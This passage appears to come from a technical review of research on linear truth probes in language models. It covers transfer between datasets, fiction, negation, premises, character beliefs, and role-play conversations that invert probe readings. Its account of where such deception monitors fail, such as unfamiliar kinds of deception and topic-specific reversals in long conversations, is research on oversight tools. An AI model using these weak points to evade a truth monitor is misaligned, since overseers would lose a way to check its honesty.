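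The second set is closer to fiction. The prompt reads "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and a true or false statement follows. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because the user now expects falsehoods. A probe for real-world truth should therefore score near 0 against these labels, and a probe for the answer the prompt calls for should score near 1. The fact-trained probes scored about 0.55, which is equivalent to 0.45 against real-world truth. After a single line of instruction, they could barely rank true statements against false ones in either sense.

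Transfer in the other direction is more informative. A probe trained on the dishonest-person set and tested on the five ordinary kinds scored about 0.28. If it had learned to detect whether a statement follows the prompt, it should have scored well above 0.5, because only a true statement satisfies a request for a fact. Instead it ranked false statements above true ones most of the time, so it had probably learned in part to detect real-world falsehood. This suggests that the model still represents some information about real-world truth under the dishonest-person instruction, in a form that probes trained on facts mostly fail to detect.

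When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of statement usually fails to find them. But the combined probe had seen examples of every kind, so its results don't show transfer to a new kind, and Ying and colleagues warn that a broadly trained detector may still miss an unfamiliar kind of deception. The general direction also doesn't encode real-world truth, because to succeed on every set the combined probe has to score falsehoods above true statements on the dishonest-person set and below them on all the others.

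### What the angle between two probes predicts

Researchers often compare two truth directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Several had found that the directions for different tasks are close to right angles, and took this as evidence that models have many separate notions of truth. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine is a rather poor guide to transfer. Across their pairs of datasets, it explained 56% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.56). A version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%:

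cos_Σ(θ_A, θ_B) = (θ_A · Σθ_B) / (√(θ_A · Σθ_A) × √(θ_B · Σθ_B))

Here θ_A is the direction learned from the training set, θ_B is the direction learned from the test set, and the covariance matrix Σ records how the numbers in the test activations vary together. The weighting matters because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest, so two probes can differ greatly along the rest and still rank every statement in nearly the same order. The 70B model's vectors have 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 100 dimensions.

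A two-dimensional example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, with θ_A = (1, 5) and θ_B = (1, −5).

Ordinary cosine: (1 − 25) / 26 = −0.92

Weighted cosine: (100 − 0.25) / (100 + 0.25) = 0.995

By the ordinary measure the two probes look almost opposite, but in use they are nearly interchangeable.

Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical reason for such a close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The covariance between the scores θ_A·x and θ_B·x is θ_A·Σθ_B, and the variance of θ_A·x is θ_A·Σθ_A. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. The probe trained on the test set is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will do well too. The measure is good for explaining a transfer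 result but less useful for forecasting one, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind of statement. Forecasting whether a probe will work inside stories, for example, requires labelled statements from inside stories.

The measure also doesn't show what two kinds of truth have in common. To study this, Ying and colleagues erased from the activations whatever allowed a linear probe to recognise one kind of truth, then trained new probes on the other kinds. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own kind of statement, but they now transferred to some kinds and failed completely on others, so the overlap between kinds is uneven. After removing the directions that several kinds share, Ying and colleagues also found directions that worked for one kind and were close to chance on the rest. Such a direction for fiction separates what happens in the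 stories from what doesn't, but it doesn't separate stories from reports, which is the distinction a user would need.

### Training a probe to treat fiction as untrue

A researcher who wants a probe to classify the Frodo line as not true can add fiction to the training set and label it "not true", but this produces a different probe. To see why, suppose the activations contain two features, t and f. Feature t is 1 if a statement is true in its own setting and −1 if it is false there. Feature f is 1 for statements about well-known fiction and 0 for all others. Bikini Bottom is the undersea town in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

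| Statement | t | f | Probe trained on facts: t | Probe trained with fiction as "not true": t − 2f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Canada | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Bikini Bottom is in France | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

In a training set of facts, f is always 0, so giving it weight would not improve the fit. If the set also includes true-in-fiction statements labeled "not true", the probe can fit the labels only by giving f a negative weight. The probes trained on these two sets agree on every fact, so no test on facts can distinguish them.

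Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, retrained probes in this way on 21 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each topic includes true and false factual statements, statements about known fiction, and statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Some invented names imitate the letter patterns of the real names, and others imitate those of the fictional names. As a control, they also used random vectors with the same overall statistics as real activations.

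At first, only true facts had the label "true". The researchers then moved one of the other groups to the "true" side, trained the probe again, and counted how many true facts it no longer labelled as true. They call these retractions. Depending on the group, the median rate across models stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. The pooled counts allow a comparison between groups, as a share of all judgments on true facts:

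| Group moved to "true" | Cities | Medicines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | 2.1% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Invented names, like real ones | 0.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| Invented names, like fictional ones | 0.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| Random vectors | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar material generally destabilizes a model's judgments more than familiar fiction does. The probe results support this for medicines, barely for words, and not for cities, where fiction caused more than twice as many retractions as invented names. Random vectors had about as much effect as anything else, so much of the change may come simply from refitting the probe.

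The low rates do fit the two-feature picture. In the table of scores above, changing the weight on f changes the score of every fictional statement but does not affect facts, since f is 0 for them. Dies and colleagues also compared the activations directly. In models such as Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, the fictional statements lay apart from all other statements, while those with invented names lay close to the true and false ones. If fiction has its own region, a linear probe can give it either label with almost no effect on how it classifies facts. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a probe trained only on facts to reject fiction.

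Retraction rates depend heavily on how the probe is fitted. With mass-mean probes, moving the random vectors to the "true" side led to retraction rates between about 30% and nearly 100%. A distant cluster can greatly shift a group's average, and therefore the probe. Dies and colleagues attribute these rates to the probe rather than to instability in the models.

They also showed the material to the model itself, putting 100 statements from one group at the start of the prompt and then asking whether a fact was true, false or neither. For cities, the median model withdrew 51% to 53% of its earlier "true" answers after invented names, and 27% after fiction. These rates are far higher than those for probes, but the probe experiment only moved labels, which left the model's activations unchanged. Its low retraction rates therefore don't show that activations stay stable when fiction comes before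 the statement.

Another weakness of labelling fiction as untrue is that the probe's feature f could be little more than "mentions a famous fictional name". The Ptolemaic astronomer's false claims are about the real Sun and Earth, so f would probably be 0 for them, and the retrained probe would behave like the original.

Another option is to give the probe a third output. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) trains a probe to sort statements into true, false and neither, and applies it to sentences of the form "Given x, P". The training labels come from a three-valued logic in which such a sentence is "neither" whenever x is false, so "Given that Oslo is in Sweden, Paris is in France" would count as neither. This is one way to train a probe not to report frame truth in a counterfactual. The study had a different purpose,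 which was to measure how often a fact kept its score when paired with another statement that the probe had not classed as false. The median across 12 models was 88% of pairings for facts about cities, 71% for medicines and 74% for words.

### Events that could not happen

A model might distinguish fantasy from reality by something other than truth. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate four categories of event: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday, which makes no sense in any world). For each pair of categories, they took pairs of sentences that differ only in the words that determine the category, subtracted one sentence's activation at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. To classify a new pair of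 sentences, they checked which one lay further along that direction.

Lepori and colleagues tested these directions on three other datasets, including one whose nonsensical sentences only reorder the words of sensible ones ("The laptop bought the teacher"). In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat the model's probability for each sentence. Predictions based on the directions also came close to human opinion. Using projections from Google's Gemma-2-9B, the researchers predicted that 9% of people would consider it possible to clean a cloud. The actual share was 5%, while a prediction from sentence probabilities was 57%. For staying awake for five days, the projections predicted 67%, and the actual share was 53%. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to appear across layers, stages of training and model sizes.

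This shows that models have information about which events are possible in the actual world, beyond what sentence probability captures. That information would help flag a story about dragons as fiction, but most of what Sherlock Holmes does is possible, as is nearly everything in a realistic novel or a fabricated news report. A model could classify all of these events correctly and still treat the novel as a factual report. Lepori and colleagues tested single sentences with no story before them, so it remains open whether models still represent a dragon as impossible once the prompt has established a world that contains dragons.

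### Failures that have nothing to do with fiction

A probe that fails inside a story may be failing for reasons unrelated to fiction, the best studied of which is negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than guessing on negated facts. To explain such failures, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) argues that truth occupies two dimensions. A general direction, t_G, separates true from false in all statements. A second, polarity-dependent direction, t_P, also separates them, but the true and false sides are reversed when statements are negated.

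The consequences are easy to work out for a mass-mean probe. Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then τ(t_G + p t_P). Training on affirmative statements alone gives a direction proportional to t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the average true activation differs from the average false one by 2(t_G − t_P), so the gap between their scores is proportional to

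(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the gap is negative and the probe is inverted. Training on affirmative and negated statements together, which had helped Marks and Tegmark, fixes this. With equal numbers of each, the t_P terms cancel and only t_G remains.

Poulis and colleagues later found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and t_G for about 10%. As the formula predicts, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were inverted on the negated versions from layer 4 to layer 10, scoring close to 1 on the kind they were trained on and close to 0 on the negated kind. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted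 for more than t_P, and probes in the middle layers transferred well to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the model's processing and not a general fact about truth directions.

This complicates using inversion as a sign of frame truth. A probe's output can invert without any influence from the story if the story's false statements contain more negations than its true ones, or if the researcher reads too early a layer.

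The models themselves often handle negation correctly. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged its negated statements perfectly even before instruction tuning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, reached a similar conclusion from the activations. They changed the form of each statement and trained a new probe on the changed versions to test whether true and false statements were still separable. Negation made no difference to how well their non-linear probes separated them. The information was there, so the earlier failures must have come from how researchers trained the probes.

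Other changes in form hurt the probes more. Haller and colleagues added typing errors and stray punctuation, put sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models and measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC on simple true-or-false statements started at 0.96 or more and fell as perplexity rose. Translation lowered it more than perplexity would suggest, although translation errors could explain some of that. With the non-linear probes, AUROC fell most steeply in the largest model, the 70B Llama, and hardly at all in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

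Because these probes were trained on the altered text, Haller and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's own representations. A frozen probe can't adapt to the altered text, so it would probably do worse. Stories and role-play often contain unusual phrasing, dialect and invented names. If a probe's AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.7 in a fairy tale, the style may be responsible, and only a comparison with factual text in an equally odd style would show whether it is.

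Probes also fail when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The difficulty began at three cities, where comparing two facts is no longer enough. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on statements about the locations of cities but did much worse on sums with two operations. The number of steps seems to matter more than the subject. Even a probe that tracked frame truth perfectly could therefore give an unreliable score to a claim about a plot that the reader must infer from several clues.

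Finally, text around a statement can change a probe's behaviour even when that text contains no story or claim. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. The angle alone may mean little, since they measured it with the ordinary cosine, but probes trained on bare statements about cities also lost much of their accuracy in certain layers. The question helped other probes. Those trained on sums with two operations transferred weakly to the facts about cities without the question, but reached 0.96 with it.

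The researchers used control prompts to separate the parts of this effect. When they kept the question and dropped the word "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright.", the directions moved away from those for bare statements, though less than with the real question. The model is unlikely to have accepted a nonsense sentence as a premise, so a study that puts a story in front of a statement needs a similar control before attributing a change in the probe to the story.

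## Experiments that put a premise or story before the statement

Researchers keep the statement fixed and change only the text before it, which affirms a premise, denies it, or replaces it with something irrelevant. This separates the effect of what the premise claims from the effect of adding text.

### Affirming and denying the premises of a science question

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports a detailed experiment of this kind on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and OLMo-7B, with and without instruction tuning.

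The first dataset, EntailmentBank, pairs school science questions with facts that support the right answer. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt then gives two premises, "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and "December is during the winter for New York", and labels them both correct or both incorrect. The last line labels the answer "December" (or "June") correct or incorrect, and the probe reads the activation at the full stop after that label. When the premises are labelled correct, they entail the true answer and contradict the false one.

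The second dataset, SNLI, consists of sentences about pictures. A premise might be "Four children are playing in some water," with "The children are wet" as the statement to judge. The model never receives the picture, so the premise is its only information about the scene.

Schouten and colleagues trained one set of probes on prompts without premises and another on prompts with affirmed premises. If a direction learned without premises still responds to them, the model does not keep its prior view of a statement separate from the view it forms in context. They fitted the probes by logistic regression, the mass-mean method and CCS. CCS did not converge reliably, so they also devised a variant that looks for a mirror. It chooses a unit vector θ to minimize the average of

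‖x⁺ − Px⁻‖², where P = I − 2θθᵀ

Here x⁺ and x⁻ are the activations for the "correct" and "incorrect" versions of a statement. The matrix P reverses the part of x⁻ that lies along θ and leaves the rest unchanged, so the loss is low when the two activations are mirror images of each other.

### Two ways to treat a denied premise

A probe's score for a statement H after a premise Q could reflect three kinds of belief. A prior belief, P(H), ignores the premise. A conditional belief, P(H | Q), takes the premise as true because the prompt asserts it. A marginal belief relies on the model's own view of whether the premise is true, and adds up the possibilities:

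P(H, Q true) + P(H, Q false)

By the rules of probability, this sum equals P(H), so an ideal reasoner with a marginal belief would not change that belief. A real model's belief might change, because the sentence about winter could help it retrieve the answer. But the change should then be the same whether the prompt labels that sentence correct or incorrect.

Schouten and colleagues start from the premise effect, which is the change in score after an affirmed premise: p(h; q⁺) − p(h). The response to a denied premise can then be expressed as a multiple of that effect:

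r = (p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / (p(h; q⁺) − p(h))

Their two error scores, which they call E3 and E4, both follow from r. The first measures departures from accepting what the prompt asserts, and the second measures departures from relying on the model's own view:

acceptance error = max(r, 0)

own-view error = |r − 1|

Suppose a probe gives the answer "December" 0.60 with no premises and 0.80 when the prompt calls them correct. The premise effect is 0.20. The errors then depend on the score after the prompt calls the premises incorrect:

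| Score after denial | r | Acceptance error | Own-view error | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | the denial counts against December |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | between the two |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 0 | affirming and denying have the same effect |
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | consistent with neither |

The two errors always add up to at least 1, so no probe can do well on both.

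The premises in EntailmentBank are true in the real world, so the prompt conflicts with reality only when it denies them. A probe that tracks real-world truth should have either almost no premise effect or a low own-view error. A probe that tracks frame truth should have a low acceptance error. How far its scores should fall after a denial depends on the question. If New York is not in the northern hemisphere and December is not in its winter, then June has the shortest days and the answer reverses. Another item denies that a tree's trunk supports the tree, but this does not make "air" the trunk's main function. Across the dataset, denial should therefore remove much of the difference between a frame-truth probe's scores for true and false answers, but need not reverse it.

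### What the probes did with the premises

The table gives average scores on EntailmentBank for Llama-2-7B, using the layer where each probe was most accurate.

| Probe | True answer, premises affirmed | True answer, denied | False answer, denied | False answer, affirmed | Acceptance error | Own-view error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
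| Mass-mean, trained without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Mass-mean, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.26 |

Premises strongly affected even the probes trained without them. When the prompt denied the premises, the gap between true and false answers shrank from 0.54 to 0.18 for logistic regression and from 0.70 to 0.03 for the mass-mean probe trained with premises. The acceptance errors are low and the own-view errors are above 1, so denying the premises generally moved scores in the opposite direction from affirming them.

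This is fairly good evidence against the idea that these probes read a fixed store of real-world facts. They largely follow what the prompt asserts, although true answers still scored slightly higher on average. The results do not show that the probes track frame truth specifically, because a probe that tracked the likely next word could produce the same pattern. The probabilities from the model's own output layer changed in a similar way, from 0.61 to 0.52 for true answers and from 0.38 to 0.49 for false ones. The prompts also do not specify how the model should interpret the denial. Schouten and colleagues remark that a false premise might set up a counterfactual scenario, but the prompt only labels a true sentence incorrect, which a model could treat as a supposition, a correction or somebody's mistake.

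The effect of a denial also depends on the layer. In Llama-2-13B, a mass-mean probe trained without premises gave true answers an average score of 0.55 at layer 9, whether the prompt affirmed or denied the premises. At layer 20, the average was 0.72 after affirmation and 0.57 after denial. The layer 9 probe seems to respond to the subject of the premises but not to the word "incorrect", though it was only 63% accurate. In Llama-2-7B, Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both more accurate than chance and unaffected by the premises. So choosing a different layer would not make these probes measure the model's prior belief.

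In the later layers of OLMo, probes on the instruction-tuned version distinguished more sharply between affirmed and denied premises than probes on the original. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with what the model otherwise represents as true. This would matter for today's assistants, which are all instruction-tuned, but the comparison covers only one pair of small models.

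The SNLI results show that a low own-view error is weak evidence that a probe tracks real-world truth. A 2024 preprint of the study used a prompt that mentioned a single picture. In Llama-2-7B, logistic regression trained with premises gave entailed statements an average score of 0.90 when the prompt labeled the description correct and 0.81 when it labeled it incorrect. The own-view error was only 0.28, even though the model never received the picture and so could have no view of it. The probe may have responded to words that often occur together, such as "water" and "wet". Or the model may have interpreted the denial as correcting only a detail, since "Four children are playing in some water" is also incorrect if there are five.

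### Premises that should make no difference

To measure the effect of irrelevant text, Schouten and colleagues replaced the letters in each premise at random, giving sentences such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk." They also tried real sentences that don't bear on the answer, such as "Light is a kind of nonliving thing." They divided the size of the resulting change in score by that of the change after the relevant premise. A value of 1 means the irrelevant text moved the score as much as the relevant premise did.

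| Logistic regression on EntailmentBank | Random letters | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, trained without premises | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained without premises | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained with premises | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-13B, trained with premises | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These figures measure only the size of the change, not its direction. Random letters may raise the score of one true answer and lower the next, while relevant premises raise the scores of true answers fairly consistently, so the averages in the previous section are still meaningful. But a user who sees one statement's score fall after a story can conclude very little, because random letters could have lowered it just as far. Training with premises roughly halved the problem in the smaller model and reduced it further in the larger one, but did not eliminate it. The unrelated sentences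 are an imperfect control because they come from EntailmentBank, where they were first selected as possibly relevant and then rejected.

### How context turns and lengthens a truth vector

A frozen probe scores every prompt along the same direction. If context rotates the direction that separates true from false statements, the probe will score the new prompt inaccurately, whether or not the model treats the premise as true. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma measured this rotation in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

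For each statement, they told the model either to support it or to refute it, once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without. They recorded the activation just before the model began its reply. The statement's truth vector is the activation before the true reply minus the activation before the false one. Writing v_c for this vector with context and v_n for the one without, they computed

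cos θ = (v_c · v_n) / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖)

relative magnitude = ‖v_c‖² / ‖v_n‖²

The angle θ between the two vectors was almost 90° in the early layers, then dropped sharply, though never to zero. It was smallest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that it mostly stayed level, but in some cases it rose again, notably when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. These passages also produced larger angles than passages that agreed with the model's knowledge.

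Context usually lengthened the truth vector in the middle layers, but the effect was smaller by the final layer. There, the relative magnitude ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across datasets for Llama and from 0.85 to 1.18 for Mistral. The measure uses squared lengths, so 1.34 means the vector was about 16% longer.

To test how much of this depends on relevance, Adarsh and colleagues compared each passage with five irrelevant ones, including random letters, ungrouped words, text from Wikipedia and passages meant for other statements. The table shows how many more degrees the relevant passage rotated the vector in the final layer than the irrelevant ones did. Each range covers the five comparisons.

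| Relevant passage | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the model's knowledge | 13.0 to 22.4 | 12.5 to 16.7 | −0.8 to 8.5 | 2.0 to 4.9 |
| Agrees with the model's knowledge | −10.3 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 4.9 | −9.1 to −1.5 | −3.1 to 1.7 |
| Synopsis of the film the statement is about | 1.1 to 7.1 | 5.4 to 13.0 | −12.1 to −2.1 | −8.5 to −0.7 |

In the two larger models, a contradictory passage had a clearly larger effect than irrelevant text. In the smaller models, relevant and irrelevant text differed mainly in how they changed the vector's length. With dense legal text, relevant and irrelevant passages often had similar effects on the models.

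However, the angle between v_c and v_n and the ratio of their lengths don't depend on which reply is true, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both vectors. The two measures therefore describe how context changes the difference between being about to support a statement and being about to refute it. Adarsh and colleagues also trained ordinary labelled probes, which worked, so the activations do carry information about truth. But the angles cannot show whether context moves that information towards frame truth. They also use the ordinary cosine, which Ying and colleagues found to be a rather poor guide to how well a probe transfers.

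Adarsh and colleagues suggest monitoring the angle in later layers to detect retrieved documents that conflict with what a model learned in training. This might work, but it would not distinguish a report from a story, because a false news article that the model treats as true and a novel that it treats as fiction can both conflict with its training.

### A story's facts and a character's beliefs

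A character in a story can also be wrong about what is true in that story. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, studied this with short stories written to test whether a reader can keep track of someone else's beliefs. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement about the pitcher follows, with one label for whether it is true in the story and another for whether Noor believes it.

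| Version | Statement | True in the story | Noor believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | no |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | no |
| Noor does not see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes |

Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true in the story, with the best results in the middle layers. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed the statement, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. With some heads, a single probe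 could sort statements into all four combinations of the two labels.

The result for Noor's belief implies that the model must already have combined the story's facts with whether she saw the swap. Her belief matches the facts if she saw it and is the opposite if she didn't. A linear probe cannot compute her belief from separate features for the facts and for what she saw, because the effect of each depends on the other.

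Noor and the pitcher are invented, so neither label is real-world truth. The label that Zhu and colleagues describe as the model's own belief records the story's facts as an all-knowing reader would see them, which is frame truth. The other label is truth according to a character inside the frame. A model could represent both perfectly whether it treated the text as a news item about a real café or as an invented exercise. The experiment does show that the same activations can carry more than one kind of frame-dependent truth, so a probe's training labels determine which kind it learns to detect.

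Mistral's answers followed the story's facts more readily than the character's beliefs. When asked directly what the character believed, it was right in 95% of cases where the belief was true but only 33% where it was false. Pushing its activations along a direction that separates the two perspectives raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85%.

A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that representations of others' beliefs become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning, and that readings of a character's belief shift with changes in wording that should not matter, while readings of the facts are fairly stable. But some changes in wording do carry information. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a behavioural study of 41 open-weight models, compares "John thinks the book is in the" with "John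 looks for the book in the". "Thinks" can suggest that John is wrong, and the choice of verb affected larger models' predictions more strongly. A probe study that changes "believes" to "knows" between prompts may therefore change what the prompt implies about the facts as well as about the character.

### Explicit suppositions

None of these experiments explicitly presents a premise as hypothetical, and no published study appears to have tested truth probes on statements after "suppose that" or "if it had been". The closest work is the "Given x, P" probe of Dies and colleagues, but that probe was trained on labels that already set the answer for false premises, so the results don't show how an ordinary truth probe treats a supposition.

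The behavioural study *Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) gave language models the sentence "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and compared the probabilities of "fish" and "cabbages" as the food that families would give their cats. In a second condition, the next sentence began with "In reality" and described what families actually do, so "fish" became the right completion even though "vegetarians" was still in the previous sentence.

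| Share of items where the model preferred "cabbages" or its equivalent | Inside the hypothetical | After "In reality" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.3% | 28.0% |
| MPNet | 66.9% | 58.1% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 57.3% |
| GPT-2 | 53.7% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 34.2% | 39.4% |

Only GPT-3 changed its preference substantially. The others mostly seemed to favour words associated with "vegetarians", whether the sentence was about the hypothetical or reality. On a smaller set written by hand, GPT-3's drop was also modest, from 68.8% to 56.2%. Li and colleagues ran these tests in 2022 on models far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the items would suit a probe experiment.

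One change would be necessary. "In that world, families feed cats cabbages" is, taken as a whole, a correct account of the hypothetical, so even a probe for real-world truth could reasonably score it as true. The sentence that sets the scene should therefore stand apart from the statement, which can then keep exactly the same words throughout. After "Suppose that cats were vegetarians", ideal probes for three of the possible targets would give these scores:

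| Next sentence | Statement | Real-world truth | Truth in the current setting | Association with "vegetarians" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We are now in that world. | Families feed cats cabbages. | low | high | high |
| We are now in that world. | Families feed cats fish. | high | low | low |
| We are back in the real world. | Families feed cats cabbages. | low | low | high |
| We are back in the real world. | Families feed cats fish. | high | high | low |

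With many such items, the first two rows would separate real-world truth from frame truth, and the last two would separate frame truth from word association. Likelihood would probably match truth in the current setting in every row, so the researcher would also need statements that are true in the setting but unlikely as continuations. An unrelated supposition, such as one about the colour of trains, would show how much of any change comes from simply adding text.

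Another of Li and colleagues' tests comes closer to measuring whether a model treats a premise as actual. They replaced "cats" with "the pets", so the model could not rely on facts learned in training. "If the pets were vegetarians" implies that they are not, while "Because the pets are vegetarians" states that they are. On the larger set of items, GPT-3 preferred "fish" in 47.6% of cases after "if" and 32.2% after "because", so it was somewhat sensitive to the grammar. A researcher could add "The pets are vegetarians" after each opening and apply a truth probe to that sentence. A probe that tracks what the model treats as actual should give a low score after "if" and a high one after "because". A probe that responds only to a recent mention of the claim should give about the same score after both.

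## Role-play and long conversations

In most experiments so far, the model only read the false material. In role-play it also produces false material, often over many exchanges, and each reply becomes part of the text it reads next. Two studies from 2026 applied truth probes in this setting, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that a conversation can make a probe rank false answers above true ones. The other found that a model can speak convincingly as Charles Darwin while the probe scores for Darwin's mistaken beliefs hardly rise.

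### Yes-or-no questions and "opposite day"

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They prepared yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes" and half with the answer "no". Generic questions were about basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") or what the model is. Topic questions were about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.)

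For each question, the researchers wrote "Yes" into the assistant's reply, recorded the activation at that word, and then did the same with "No". The probe could therefore score both answers, including the one the model would not have given. They trained it by logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions and summarised its results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, a⁺ is the true answer to question q, and a⁻ is the false one. If the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −3 and −1, the question adds −2. The margin is negative when the false answers' total score is higher than the true answers' total, which is a form of inversion. Anything in the prompt that shifts both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged, which is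 useful because the conversation about consciousness lowered the scores of true and false answers alike. But because the margin is a sum, a few strongly reversed questions can make it negative even when many others keep their order.

The first test used a short prompt that declared today "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt then gave two example questions with false answers, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Without the prompt, the probe separated true answers from false ones cleanly. The separation became much weaker after the announcement and reversed after the examples. The same happened with a probe for ethical judgments, and with both kinds of probe on another model, Qwen3 14B.

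This inversion is little evidence of what the model represents as true, because on opposite day the prescribed answer is the false one. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect the prescribed answer, which is normally also the true one because developers train assistants to answer truthfully. The team therefore trained a new probe with added examples of the generic questions after the opposite-day prompt, keeping the real-world labels so that the probe could not rely on the prescribed answer or the likely one. The results below come from this more robust probe unless stated otherwise.

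### Conversations that reverse the probe

Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two long conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part, and tested the probe at successive points in each. One was a published exchange in which a person discusses consciousness with a chatbot. In the other, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually describes itself as a god.

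In both cases the margin for topic questions fell below zero, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly where it was. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Gemma's accuracy | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Questions about the model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
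| Questions about consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Questions about chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

These conversations reversed the probe only on the topics under discussion, whereas opposite day had reversed the whole of the earlier probe. The "true" answers about consciousness are open to dispute because the labels assume that a language model has no experiences. The chakras conversation gives firmer evidence because its claims are more plainly false.

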